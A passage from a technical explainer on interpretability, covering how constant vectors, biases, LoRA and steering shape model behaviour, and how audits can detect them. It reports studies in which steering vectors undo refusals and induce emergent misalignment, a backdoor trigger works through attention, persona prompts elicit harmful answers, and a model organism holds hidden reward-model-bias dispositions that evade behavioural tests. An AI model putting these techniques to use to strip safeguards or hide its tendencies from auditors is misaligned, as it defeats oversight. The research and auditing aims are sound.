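| Keys | $q_i \cdot b_k$ to the score of every token | None, unless the model encodes position in the keys |
| Values | $b_v$ to the head's output | The same vector at every token |
| MLP neurons ($b_1$) | A constant to each neuron's input | Neurons fire more or less often |
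| MLP output ($b_2$) | $b_2$ to the residual stream | The same vector at every token |

A key bias normally adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. But Llama and Qwen models rotate each key, including its bias, by an angle that depends on the key's position, so the bias raises scores more at some distances between tokens than at others. A value bias adds the same vector to the head's output whichever tokens the head attends to, because the attention weights add up to one.

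These constants can be large. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026), which compresses the keys and values that a model keeps in memory, reports that the constant offset makes up most of the length of the compressed vectors in Qwen2.5. Most of the compressed format's precision went to this constant, leaving too little for the differences between tokens. The paper's method computes the constant from the model's weights, stores it once, and adds it back whenever the model reads a key or value.

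Analysts often move a bias to a more convenient place in the model. For example, a head's value bias $b_v$ adds the same vector $b_vW_O$ to the residual stream on every input, where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. An analyst can therefore delete $b_v$ and add $b_vW_O$ to the attention block's bias without changing the model's output on any input. The constant then no longer belongs to any head, so a list of each head's contributions doesn't include it.

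Some papers leave biases out of their equations. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) omits them from its attention equations, although one of its two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes from a family that has them. The experiments ran on the real model, so the omission doesn't affect the results, but anyone who rebuilt one of Qwen's attention heads from the equations would get the wrong attention weights.

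### How a constant moves a threshold

A single unit is enough to see how a constant can change a response. Its output is

$$y = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Suppose $w \cdot x$ is normally distributed across tokens, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only $b$ changes in the table.

| $b$ | Share of tokens on which the unit fires | Output when $w \cdot x = 0$ | Output when $w \cdot x = 1.5$ | Output when $w \cdot x = 3$ |
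|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Raising $b$ from −2 to 0 makes the unit fire about 22 times as often. The unit still responds most strongly to the same inputs because $w$ hasn't changed. An analyst who labelled the unit from those inputs would therefore probably give it the same label in every row. If the unit detected dangerous requests and the model refused whenever it fired, the model would refuse one request in 44 with $b = -2$ and half of all requests with $b = 0$.

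The same change in $b$ also changes the output by different amounts for different inputs. When $b$ rises from −2 to −1, the output rises by 0 if $w \cdot x = 0$, by 0.5 if $w \cdot x = 1.5$, and by 1 if $w \cdot x = 3$.

A steering vector $s$, which researchers add to the residual stream, works in much the same way. Ignoring normalisation, a unit that reads the steered stream computes

$$w \cdot (x + s) + b = w \cdot x + (b + w \cdot s)$$

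Adding $s$ is therefore equivalent to changing the unit's bias by $w \cdot s$. Each unit has its own $w$, so one vector can make thousands of units fire more easily and thousands of others less easily. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors to BitFit, an older method that fine-tunes only a model's existing biases. A model like Llama has no biases to fine-tune, but researchers can add steering vectors to it.

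### Fine-tuning that mostly adds one vector

Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights, so its effect on the activations can differ for every token. A popular and cheaper version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In the simplest case, rank 1, the correction to a layer with input $x$ is

$$\Delta W x = (a \cdot x)\,d$$

where $a$ and $d$ are learned vectors. The correction always points along $d$, but its size depends on the input. LoRA of rank 64 can combine up to 64 such directions.

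Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA sometimes learns something much simpler than it could. They studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers facts from its fine-tuning data that the data never states. For example, after training on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, a model may be able to identify City 12345 as Tokyo. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks from earlier studies.

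| Task | What the model learns in training | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | To always choose the risky option, or always the safe one | Whether the model describes itself as risky or safe |
| Risk backdoor | To choose the risky option only if the prompt contains a trigger | Whether the model reports having a backdoor |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a codename | The city's real name and facts about it |
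| Functions | Outputs of a function with a codename, such as $3x + 2$ | A description of the function in words or code |

A rank-64 LoRA in the MLP of one layer did as well as LoRA in all layers on the risky-or-safe test. The best results came around layer 22. On the functions and locations tests, LoRA in all layers hardly worked, while LoRA in one well-chosen layer did. The researchers think the all-layer version overfitted.

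They then examined the vectors that the single-layer LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the three tasks without a backdoor, the cosine similarity between any two of these vectors was almost always close to 1 or −1, so LoRA was adding vectors along nearly the same line, even on the unrelated passage. This doesn't prove that it was adding a constant, because the vectors could still vary in size or sign.

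To test that, Wang and colleagues averaged the directions of the added vectors, scaled the result to LoRA's typical strength, and used it as a steering vector. On the function $3x + 2$, this vector matched LoRA in early layers, but its results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch worked better, performing at least as well as LoRA on all the tests without a backdoor. These vectors were constant in value, but the researchers added them only at the codename in the locations and functions tasks, and only at the last token before the answer in the others.

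Some of the vectors extracted from LoRA were easy to interpret. The one for safe behaviour pointed towards output tokens such as "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, although "clarinet" was also in the top ten. Those for locations and functions didn't appear interpretable. The trained vector for a function was very different from the obvious candidate, the model's activations on the function's real name minus those on its codename. Training again from another random start gave a different vector. Many constants can apparently produce the same behaviour, so failing to find a particular direction in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

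The researchers hypothesize that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that various circuits use these representations. A vector that activates such a concept would then affect everything those circuits do, including on tasks that never appeared in training.

### How a constant can act only when a trigger is present

In the backdoor task, adding the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, gave almost 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. This is surprising because the model has to behave differently depending on whether the trigger is present, which seems to need something more complicated than a constant.

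Wang and colleagues suggest that attention supplies the condition. If $h$ is the last token's residual stream and $W_Q$ produces its query, adding $s$ changes the score of each token $j$ by a fixed amount for that token's key:

$$(W_Q(h + s)) \cdot k_j = (W_Q h) \cdot k_j + (W_Q s) \cdot k_j$$

Suppose the trigger's key matches $W_Q s$ and no other key does. In a prompt of 100 tokens that all score 0, the trigger normally gets 1% of the attention. If the vector raises its score to 6, it gets 80%. The head then copies the trigger's value vector to the last token, and if that value happens to point towards risk, the model makes the risky choice. In a prompt without the trigger, the same vector hardly changes the attention, because no key matches the query it adds.

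To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working, which suggests that the vector's effect depends on changing where the last token attends. They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't directly show that the trigger's value vector points towards risk. The model also failed a test of whether it could report its own backdoor, but so did the model with LoRA, so the failure is weak evidence about constants in particular.

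An attribution graph would miss this mechanism, because it freezes attention.

### Reinforcement learning with nothing but added vectors

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned constants can improve mathematical reasoning in four language models, even though every problem needs a different solution. They added one vector to the residual stream after each layer, initialized the vectors at zero, and trained only them with reinforcement learning. The model got a reward when it wrote the correct answer in a box. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant training about 131,000 parameters instead of 8 billion.

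The table compares these vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. It gives the percentage of correct answers when training and testing used the same kind of problem.

| Problems | Model | Original | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
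| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieved 80% to 116% of the gain from full fine-tuning. They scored lower than LoRA in 13 of 16 comparisons, including tests where the model was trained on one set of problems and tested on the other. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, where the vectors scored 45.2% and LoRA 52.5%. The paper attributes the difference to LoRA's finer control over what it adds at each token.

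The low starting scores make the gains look more impressive than they are. Correct answers got no credit unless they were in a box, so part of the jump from 0.6% to 73.8% is probably the model learning the required format, which is the kind of change one would expect from a constant. The instruction-tuned Llama model started at 66.0%, so its gain is probably a better measure of improved mathematics.

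*Small Vectors, Big Effects* repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model, the same instruction-tuned Llama model and harder problems. It also tested the original models with both sampling, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The trained models in the table used sampling, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks.

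| Model | Original, sampled | Original, greedy | Vectors in all layers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors again come close to full fine-tuning. However, greedy decoding alone gives the original Llama model about 70% of the vectors' improvement, and the original Qwen model more than a third. Much of this training's effect, especially on Llama, could therefore come from making the model choose high-probability tokens more consistently, which a constant can do without adding any mathematical skill.

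### Why one vector does different things on different inputs

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues also trained a vector in only one layer at a time, which makes its effect easier to trace. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer gave about half the gain of full fine-tuning. No later layer processes this vector, so it adds a nearly fixed amount to each token's score. It mostly made the word "To" more likely, and only as the first word of the answer. When they added "To" to the end of each prompt and left the model unchanged, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

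A constant vector can act mainly on the first word because softmax turns equal changes in score into unequal changes in probability. Adding 3 to a token's score raises a probability of 10% to 69%, but a probability of 0.01% to only 0.2%. "To" is a plausible way to begin a solution but an unlikely continuation at most later points, so the model's predictions without the vector largely determine where it matters.

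A constant vector added in an earlier layer also stops being constant as later layers process it. One layer later, the shifts in the residual stream still pointed in similar directions across tokens, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. By the middle of the network, the similarity was much lower but still above 0.3. An analyst looking only at later layers would see a shift that varies from token to token and might not suspect that it began as a constant.

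The same thing happens in image generation, even though the output has to differ for every prompt. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, took six image models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to write requested text correctly. They froze each model's original version and fitted vectors to make its outputs match those of the improved version. The vectors were the same for every prompt, though they could differ between early and late steps of generating an image. These vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement. On two of the tasks, vectors trained directly with reinforcement learning produced slightly larger gains than changing the models' weights did.

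In one of these models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Meral and colleagues found that the vectors changed the information that image tokens received from the prompt's tokens through attention. When the researchers made the image tokens attend to the original model's keys and values for the prompt instead, only 20.5% of the gain in text accuracy remained. The prompt still determined which words to draw, and the vectors helped the image tokens use that information better.

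Steering with the average difference between the improved model's activations and the original's recovered only 21.5% of the gain in text accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the fitted vectors. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the average accounted for nearly all of their effect. A constant could therefore reproduce the change between two models even if their average difference is small or seems irrelevant.

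### Can a constant make a model misaligned?

After training on narrowly bad data, GPT-4o misbehaved on unrelated questions, an example of emergent misalignment. Adding the direction of a single "toxic persona" latent could also cause this misbehaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the average effect of such fine-tuning is enough to cause it.

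They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and ran each model on the same 6,000 programming requests before and after fine-tuning. The average difference in activations gave one vector per layer. They then tripled these vectors and added them to a few layers of the original model while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. The table gives the share of the StrongREJECT benchmark's harmful requests that got a harmful and coherent answer.

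| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The vectors increased harmful answers in every model. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so a disturbance of this size isn't enough by itself to break the model's safety training. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B.

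This is good evidence that a constant can undo refusals, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through one. In Gemma and Llama, the vectors caused many harmful answers even though fine-tuning had slightly reduced the number of such answers. The effect also depends on the vectors' strength. When Cao and colleagues varied it in Qwen3.5-27B, the vectors at their natural size led to harmful answers on only 0.3% of requests. The rate peaked at 37.4% at 2.5 times that size, and at five times the model produced mostly incoherent text. The main experiment on this model also added vectors in four consecutive layers. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total shift was probably much larger than any that occurs in the fine-tuned model.

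The benchmark also measures something narrower than emergent misalignment. It tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, while the original finding was that models gave harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions, and a model can do either without the other.

A constant can also have the opposite effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty, with a vector from the original model, lowered this rate and partly restored the average alignment score. On a separate honesty test, the steered model did better than the original.

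### Behaviours that a constant failed to produce

A bias can change how often a single unit fires but not what the unit detects. A vector in a deep network can do more, because it changes which units are active and where heads attend, but it can act only through the existing weights. The clearest evidence for this limit comes from image models. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to reproduce the effect of training a model to draw a new person. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters did better. For reinforcement learning, however, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage on most of the models.

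The mathematics results fit this limit too, but they don't prove that the models already had the necessary skills. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the vectors worked because reinforcement learning strengthens existing abilities. They acknowledge that this assumes a steering vector can only amplify what the network already contains. The assumption is plausible, since 131,000 numbers that are the same for every problem leave little room for new methods of solving equations, but the vectors' success can't be independent evidence for it.

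Some behaviours are hard to steer even though the model can presumably produce them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering vectors often failed to make a model follow complicated formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. Hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to increase. The difference may arise because a constant can set a general tendency more easily than it can control a series of separate decisions, each of which depends on the text so far.

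Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had inconsistent effects on many of them, and on some prompts it had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between examples with and without the behaviour all pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

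That conclusion may be too strong, because the vectors in that study were averages of activation differences. In the image models, a fitted constant succeeded on text accuracy where averaging failed, so a trained vector might also control some of the 36 behaviours. Researchers could test this by training a vector and a LoRA of the same size on each behaviour that averaging failed to control. If only the LoRA worked, the behaviour would probably need a change that depends on the input.

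## Could safety-relevant computation sit in these components?

Researchers can undo a model's refusals by adding a few fixed vectors, so a constant can change safety behaviour. It is harder to establish whether the always-active components of an ordinary trained model do anything similar, and the answer depends on what one thinks those components do.

Suppose a model tends to agree with its users. The weakest claim is that the background stores this disposition, for example as a latent that is active in every conversation and pushes towards agreement. A stronger claim is that the background sets the threshold for how wrong a user has to be before other circuits make the model object. The strongest claim is that the background computes something that depends on the input, such as whether the user is wrong. A strict constant can't do that, because it has the same value whether the user is right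 or wrong.

| Component | Could it store a disposition? | Could it set a threshold? | Could it compute something about the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias term | Yes | Yes | No |
| Massive activation | Yes | Yes, through normalisation and attention | Hardly, since its value barely varies |
| Attention sink | Yes, if its value vector isn't near zero | Yes, by holding a head back until another token scores higher | Yes, since the attention it receives depends on the text |
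| Dense latent | Yes | Yes, as with the pair that regulates confidence | Yes, as with latents that track the current topic |
| Reconstruction error | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the untraceable refusal of a scrambled request suggests |

### The default "can't answer" circuit

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a well-documented default of this kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. When they asked about the same invented person in the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, the model apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a record of him.

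In the attribution graph for the apology, latents related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" latents pushed harder towards apologising. The "can't answer" latents fire when an assistant questions a premise or lacks information. They received input from latents for unfamiliar names and directly from latents that fire broadly on chat-formatted prompts. This suggests that the "can't answer" latents are on by default in any chat.

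When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents were weaker or inactive, because latents for known people and known answers inhibited them. In simplified form, their activation is

$$r = \max(0,\; c + u - k)$$

where $c$ comes from the chat format, $u$ from an unfamiliar name and $k$ from a known one. Suppose $c$ is 2, $u$ is 1 for Batkin, and the path towards naming a sport has a strength of 2. In a chat, $r$ is 3 and the model apologises. In plain text, $c$ is 0, so $r$ is only 1 and the model names a sport. Comparing Batkin with Jordan in the chat format would reveal $u$ and $k$ but not $c$, which is the same for both.

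Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing latents in the real model. They also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and one by Josh Batson, who is less famous. Without any intervention, the model credited Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write and declined to name one by Batson.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate known-answer latents | The model names a seemingly random sport |
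| Michael Jordan | Inhibit known-answer latents | It sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate unknown-name latents | It still doesn't refuse |
| Josh Batson | Activate known-answer latents | It makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-answer latents | It eventually declines to answer |

Most of these results fit the circuit. In the Karpathy case, the known-answer latents were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. The name's familiarity was apparently enough to switch off the default, even though the model couldn't give the correct answer.

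The third row doesn't fit, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the latents' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. These interventions also do not change $c$. Suppressing the chat-format latents and checking whether the model starts to invent answers would test the default more directly.

Still, this is good evidence that a component active in every chat can set a threshold. The chat-format latents seem to determine how familiar a name must be before the model answers, even though they carry no information about Batkin or Jordan.

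### Does the default extend to harmful requests?

Models may decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer, such as one about an unknown athlete, through the same mechanism they use to refuse dangerous requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has a request the model lacks the knowledge to answer, a request it should refuse for safety reasons, and a harmless, answerable version of each. They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a version of each they had fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal.

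For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the answerable prompts from the average on the refused ones. In all six models, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained on safety refusals also correctly classified 81–86% of the knowledge cases, but one trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58–63% of the safety cases, where guessing would give 50%.

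The two kinds of refusal therefore have a lot in common, but this doesn't show that safety refusals are also on by default. The subtraction removes anything present on both refused and answered prompts, which would include the default.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb, their graph showed latents for dangerous requests combining with latents for chat dialogue to activate the refusal latents. The chat format therefore contributes to this refusal too, but it can't be sufficient, or the model would refuse every request.

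Evidence also suggests that detecting harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, which leaves room for a threshold between them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering a model along one direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along another makes it refuse without changing its internal assessment of the request, so a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together to make refusals more robust.

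### A disposition that is active in every conversation

The clearest case of a stored disposition comes from a model organism. Reward models, which score answers during training, can have biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. The organism's training data described a list of such biases, some of them from a fictional study. Further training taught it to act on some of the listed biases, and it then began to act on others from the list.

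Lindsey and colleagues found a latent in this model that represented reward-model biases. On ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text discussed the fictional study or its biases. But it was active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried, whatever the topic, and on only one of them once they removed the chat format. Five related latents were active on 19% to 100% of the chat prompts and at most 3% of the unformatted ones.

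Inhibiting these latents changed what the model organism wrote. It often followed a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, and inhibiting the latents lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, 42% of sampled continuations mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote. With the latents inhibited, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

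However, training stored only part of the disposition in always-active latents. When the researchers asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the push towards this answer came from ordinary recipe latents, which had apparently acquired a direct connection to the word.

A frequency filter would keep the bias latent if the analyst measured frequency on ordinary text, where the latent is rarely active, but might well remove it if the analyst used chats, where it is always active. Either way, a contrast between two chat prompts would tend to cancel it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that inspecting latents tied to the chat format could reveal a model's most ingrained characteristics, though here they already knew what the model's training was designed to produce.

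### A direction for the default persona

Commercial chat models have a default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average activation when the model answered as itself. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

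It closely resembled the main direction along which the roles differed. The default persona was near one end of that direction, close to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, and characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other end.

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. These prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. Steering towards the default persona significantly reduced harmful answers. The models usually still responded, but redirected the answer towards something harmless.

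In another experiment, the models first answered an unrelated question in some role and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the default persona along the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis doesn't measure harmfulness itself, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

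The researchers then prevented the models from moving too far from the default. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it, they changed the residual stream $h$ to

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

This raises $h$'s value along the axis to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves $h$ unchanged. Applied in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama, it cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four capability benchmarks. The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, because the layers and $\tau$ were chosen after comparing many settings.

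The default persona looks like a background disposition. In ordinary use, the model stays near one end of the axis, so two everyday prompts would differ little along it. Lu and colleagues could see it because they compared the default with hundreds of alternative personas. The model's position isn't strictly constant, though, since models stayed near the default when they helped with code or writing but drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted over half of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis.

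The axis is a direction in the residual stream, and several components could supply the model's usual value along it. Lu and colleagues' experiments show that this value matters, but not whether it comes from biases, dense latents or attention to a sink. An SAE could also store the average value in its decoder bias, and then no latent would represent it.

### Refusal decisions on template tokens

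The template tokens between a user's message and the assistant's answer are the same in every chat, so analysts may be tempted to ignore them as background.

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusals depend on the chat template's tokens. The researchers paired harmful and harmless instructions of equal length and ran them through six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful instructions, attention from the last token tended to shift from the instruction to the template. In one head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, it moved from the word "tea" to the template's word "assistant".

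To test whether this shift matters, the researchers took a harmful prompt and replaced the value vectors at some positions with those from its harmless partner. They used a linear probe on the final layer, with an average accuracy of 98.7%, to measure how inclined the model was to comply. Replacing the template's values in a few important heads made compliance much more likely, while replacing the instruction's values had little effect. For most models, a large gap between the two effects remained even with many more heads included. Replacing the template's values while the models wrote full answers made them comply with many more harmful requests.

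The template's tokens look like background because they are constant, but their activations depend on the request. By the middle layers, these activations contain information about whether the request is harmful, and the computation at the last token uses it. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found that "harmful request" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku often fire on the line breaks between the request and the word "Assistant". An analysis that left out these tokens would miss much of the computation that leads to a refusal.

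The decision to refuse also takes effect in the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers on a safety benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It also reports that safety-trained models differed from their versions without safety training mostly in the first few output tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) can therefore estimate how likely a refusal is from the first token alone. A constant that made these openings slightly less likely could turn a refusal into compliance, even if it had no noticeable effect on the rest of the text.

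### Changing sinks and massive activations

A few studies have measured safety behaviour while changing the background components themselves. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, studied attention sinks in models that someone fine-tunes on partly harmful data. For each head $h$, they measured the average attention to the sink, $\alpha_h$, on harmful requests with harmful answers and on harmful requests with refusals. They call the difference sink divergence:

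$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

The heads were split about evenly between positive and negative values. In one set of models, the number of heads with a positive value rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data rose from 0 to 50%. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty on positive values during fine-tuning, which improved on earlier defences by 5.9% to 11.3% on three safety benchmarks.

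These results show that sink strength depends on the text and can be related to safety, but not that sinks cause harmful behaviour. A change of 27 heads is small, and harmful answers differ from refusals in length and style as well as in harmfulness. Computing the penalty also requires examples of harmful answers and refusals, and those examples could help for reasons unrelated to sinks. Liu and colleagues tried to test the causal role by switching heads off, but they report the result inconsistently. They write in a heading and in the conclusion that disabling heads with positive divergence reduces harmfulness, but in a sentence between the two they write that it increases harmfulness. Even a clear result would leave the sink's role uncertain, because switching off a head removes everything it does.

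The closest evidence on massive activations comes from the experiment in which Shi and colleagues masked the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B. When they also masked 70% of the dimensions during safety fine-tuning, the model complied with fewer unsafe requests (its Sorry-Bench score fell from 3.2 to 1.7) and handled harmless ones better (its XSTest score rose from 66.2 to 70.6). With safety training based on preferences between pairs of answers, the mask raised the XSTest score from 72.3 to 75.0 and lowered the share of successful attacks on another benchmark by one percentage point.

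If the first token only set a threshold for refusal, weakening it should make the model refuse either more or fewer requests, harmful and harmless alike. To improve both scores, the model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Shi and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that a rigid first token makes attention less responsive to the input. However, these tests don't isolate massive activations any better than the earlier ones did.

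### The sceptical case

There is good reason to doubt that much of this matters in practice, because refusal seems to depend mainly on other parts of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) took two pairs of models and copied weights from the safety-trained model in each pair into the version without safety training. The refusals that carried over depended mostly on MLP weights, particularly in the middle of the network, and much less on attention weights. This is evidence against attention sinks being the main place where safety training is stored. It doesn't rule out the other always-active components, because MLPs also contain biases and produce dense signals, and copying a whole block transfers its constant and input-specific parts together.

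There is good experimental evidence that many background components also have routine functions. Attention sinks let idle heads contribute little to the output, massive activations help create sinks, and some dense latents track position in the text. The evidence is fairly persuasive for massive activations, since replacing them with their averages hardly affects ordinary text prediction. It is weaker for dense latents, more than half of which have no known function. These experiments mostly measured perplexity, entropy or general benchmarks, and did not test effects on refusals or honesty.

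Even latents that only regulate confidence can affect safety. In the earlier example, halving the scores raised the less likely token's probability from 12% to 27%. If that token began a compliant answer and the other a refusal, the model would comply more than twice as often. The experiment that found a pair of confidence-regulating latents in Gemma 2 2B measured entropy, so it is unknown whether this happens with real refusals.

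A complex plan needs information about the situation, and a constant can't contain the steps for deceiving a particular user about a particular file. This limits what biases and massive activations could do on their own. But a constant can supply the motive while other circuits supply the details. In the model organism, the bias latents combined with poetry latents to produce a verse and with law latents to produce advice about 9-1-1. An auditor might notice the input-specific part of such a plan, but perhaps not the motive behind it.

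The objection is also weaker for the parts of the background that vary. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break before the second line. Changing these latents affected the ending only when the change was made at that token. Line breaks can become attention sinks in some other models. This one may not have been a sink, but the result shows that a model can store a plan at a token with almost no meaning of its own.

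Finally, testers can often find a disposition that matters from the model's behaviour, without looking inside it. The model organism added its extra verse about 85% of the time, and anyone who requested a few poems would have noticed. A threshold is easier to miss, because a model whose refusals only just succeed behaves normally until an unusual prompt makes one fail. The default persona is similar. The models that Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of plain requests, and the weakness appeared only with particular personas or in certain long conversations. Behavioural tests can find such a weakness only if they include the right prompts, and they would be less reliable still if a model deliberately concealed its tendencies.

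## How can an audit check them?

When behavioural tests might miss a tendency, an auditor can look for it in the model's activations. The best-tested way to find a constant in them is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which compares a fine-tuned model with its original version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues developed ADL and tested it on 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). ADL can show that fine-tuning added a constant and roughly what it is about, but an auditor needs other checks to find which component carries the constant and whether it affects safety.

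### The Activation Difference Lens

The auditor runs both models on the same 10,000 texts from a general web corpus, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, the auditor subtracts the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over all the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\mathrm{orig}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

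Here $x_n$ is a text and $j$ is the token's position. Averaging over unrelated texts cancels most of what depends on the text and keeps the shift that fine-tuning added everywhere. An opening marker can attend only to itself, so its difference is identical in every text and averaging cancels nothing. The calculation takes little compute, because each model processes only 50,000 tokens.

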